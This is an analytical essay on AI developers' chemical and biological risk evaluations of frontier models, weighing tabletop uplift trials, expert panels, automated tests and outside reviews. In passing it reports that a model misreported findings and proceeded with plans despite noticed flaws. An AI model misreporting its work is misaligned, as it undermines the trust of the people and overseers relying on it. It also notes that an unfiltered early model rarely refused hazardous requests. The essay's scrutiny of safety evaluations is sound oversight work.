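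There is a separate dispute over whether to count gains by teams that already have a specialist. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment of its models, accepts that the main scenario is a model substituting for a specialist, but worries about looking only at that one. The worry has some force, because a model may also make a team that already has its specialist more dangerous. Anthropic itself thought that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of developing a novel weapon.

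### The September repeat

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and Frontier Design Group set the same kind of task, again with 16 hours and an AI expert for each biologist. This time two specialist teams and three generalist teams took part. The specialists scored marginally higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest score for innovation.

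Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists largely overcome the gap in expertise in this scenario but that specialists keep a modest advantage, and Anthropic agreed. The evidence for this advantage came partly from watching the teams work. Specialists noticed a trade-off the model had not mentioned between parts of a design, and they were better at steering the model towards alternatives. This conclusion is more cautious than "nullified" and probably more accurate, but the scores support it only loosely.

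The best generalist team's success is less impressive than it sounds because it would often happen by chance. If all five teams were equally good, the best of the three generalist teams would beat at least one of the two specialist teams 90% of the time on any one measure. If the specialists were one standard deviation better, it would still do so 64% of the time.

The graders' difficulty is also ambiguous, because such a small test can easily miss a real difference. There are ten ways to pick two plans out of five, so a grader who guessed would name both specialist plans one time in ten. Even a perfect answer from one grader would therefore not have been significant at the 5% level. A grader who could recognise the author's background in 80% of plans would still make at least one mistake in five plans about two times in three.

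Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The June graders had estimated that people could produce such plans in 40 to 95 working days, so the participants presumably meant that it was impossible in 16 hours, or impossible for them. Either way, they were judging the task without the model, which none of them had tried.

The September repeat changed the model as well as the participants. The June teams had used the final version of Mythos 5, while people in the September tests generally used an earlier version of the new model that lacked the usual safety training. Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses were more pronounced in that version. Any of these changes could explain why generalists did better in June and specialists did better in September, but chance would be enough to explain it, because with so few teams, which group comes out slightly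 ahead is close to random.

Together, the exercises make a very large specialist advantage unlikely, at least on this task and when everyone has the model, but they cannot distinguish a modest advantage from none. Even if we assume that the true gap was the same both times and pool all eleven teams, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The agreement between the exercises is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different tasks, because a task that happened to need little specialist knowledge would have favoured generalists both times.

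### What decided the two determinations

Anthropic weighed the exercises alongside expert ratings and automated tests. The table shows some of the main evidence.

| Evidence | Mythos 5, June | Mythos 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Generalists took the top two of six places | Specialists marginally ahead among five teams |
| Expert ratings | Two biology experts put it level with or above a knowledgeable specialist | Median of 2 out of 4 in biology; two chemistry experts put it level with a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0 |
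| Automated modelling task, compared with 57 people | Above the 75th percentile; one attempt produced a better design than the best person | Above the 75th percentile; one attempt made better predictions than the best person |
| Weaknesses that counted most against CB-2 | Few new ideas, poor strategic judgement | The same, plus misreported findings and badly calibrated technical detail |
| Determination | Below CB-2, but near the border | Below CB-2, with some uncertainty |

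The automated task had the largest human comparison group, but it tested the model working alone. Anthropic describes success on it as necessary but insufficient for designing something new. The task could have provided strong evidence against CB-2 if the model had scored poorly, but it could not establish that a model met CB-2.

In June the case for CB-2 rested on the tabletop result, another automated test, and experts who said the model had done work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do. Against this, Anthropic said that the model mostly recombined published knowledge, rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and carried out plans even when it had noticed flaws in them. Every plan in the five-team trial had also contained a critical gap.

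Much of this contrary evidence came from watching people use the model, some of them in the same tabletop exercise. It shows what kinds of mistakes the model makes, but not how often it makes them or whether they would stop a team from succeeding. Two generalist teams had written the best plans in June with a model that had these weaknesses. The weaknesses may matter less than Anthropic thought, or writing a plan to protect a crop may not have required the abilities the model lacked.

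Anthropic leaned towards the second view. It argued that AI usually does less well in real work than in well-specified tests, an effect it knew best from software engineering. This is plausible, but one could use it to discount almost any favourable result. Anthropic published benchmarks for its automated tests before reporting the scores, but none for the tabletop exercise, so readers cannot tell what result would have changed its mind. It could have said in advance, for example, that a win by generalists would count towards CB-2 only if their plans contained an idea that the graders considered new.

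The June assessment included one trial with a comparison group that lacked the model. Seven chemists worked alone with Mythos 5, and three worked alone with only the internet. Anthropic reported that the model provided "significant uplift" over the internet-only group but gave no scores for either group. Three people can be chosen from ten in 120 ways, so with random assignment the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, which is low enough for a significant result. However, a standard two-sided test would reach significance only if the groups differed by about 1.6 standard deviations. If Anthropic meant "statistically significant", the trial therefore probably exaggerated the effect, and if it meant "important", readers need the scores to judge. The trial also tested whether the model helps people with chemistry training, not whether it lets them match a leading specialist.

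The determination affected Anthropic's next steps less than one might expect. Anthropic restricted access to advanced biology capabilities in Claude Fable 5, the general release of Mythos 5, and offered them to vetted users instead. It kept the same restrictions for the 5.1 models, although it had not applied them to weaker models such as Claude Opus 5.

### Outside reviews

In one outside review of the public evidence, the reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to meet CB-2 but objected that the judgement depends too heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemistry. They wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts and develop new automated tests, since slow human evaluations may not keep up with the models.

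The objection that the panels are too small is a strong one. Anthropic's rule for Mythos Preview had called for top ratings from at least a third of its experts, and no expert has yet given any model that rating. But if a third of all suitable experts would give it, a panel of three would include none of them 30% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a panel of ten. One person can also greatly change a small panel's average. The three chemistry experts' median was 3, but a single 0 pulled their average down to 2.

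The reviewers also worried that the model could have done better on the automated modelling task than Anthropic's test showed. The model had a budget of a million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), worth about $50. The people it competed against could spend two to three hours, which costs several hundred dollars at a specialist's wage. A larger budget might have raised the model's score.

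The reviewers were most troubled that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence. They pointed to SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic risk report as a pattern to follow, in which an outside body sees the non-public data behind a determination, asks follow-up questions and publishes its own conclusion. METR had worked similarly on automated research, using non-public material from Anthropic to review the February report. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not.

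Such access would be especially useful for the tabletop exercises. With the individual scores, a reviewer could see by how much the generalists won and how closely the graders agreed. But access would not make a sample of eleven teams better evidence of how other teams would perform.

### What other developers tested

Other developers have relied more on tests without human participants. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Results from such tests are easy to compare between companies, unlike those from a tabletop exercise.

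In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) singles out three biology tests from OpenAI's November assessment, all of which measure the model alone. In the first, the model estimated whether experiments would support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In the second, it developed new methods for prediction tasks in biology, and OpenAI graded their novelty and accuracy separately. The third measured how much of a simulated laboratory procedure the model could carry out.

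The novelty test addresses one of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying, and OpenAI can repeat it without recruiting anyone. None of the three can show whether a generalist using the model would match a specialist, because that also depends on what the person contributes. Small samples are still a problem even without participants. If a model predicted 15 of 21 experiments correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 50% to 86%, and it could be wider if results from the same academic resemble one another.

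OpenAI gave outsiders access before the release. SecureBio received the model on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found mixed changes in biological capability rather than a distinct step up. It also found that an early version, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in one hazardous test. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.
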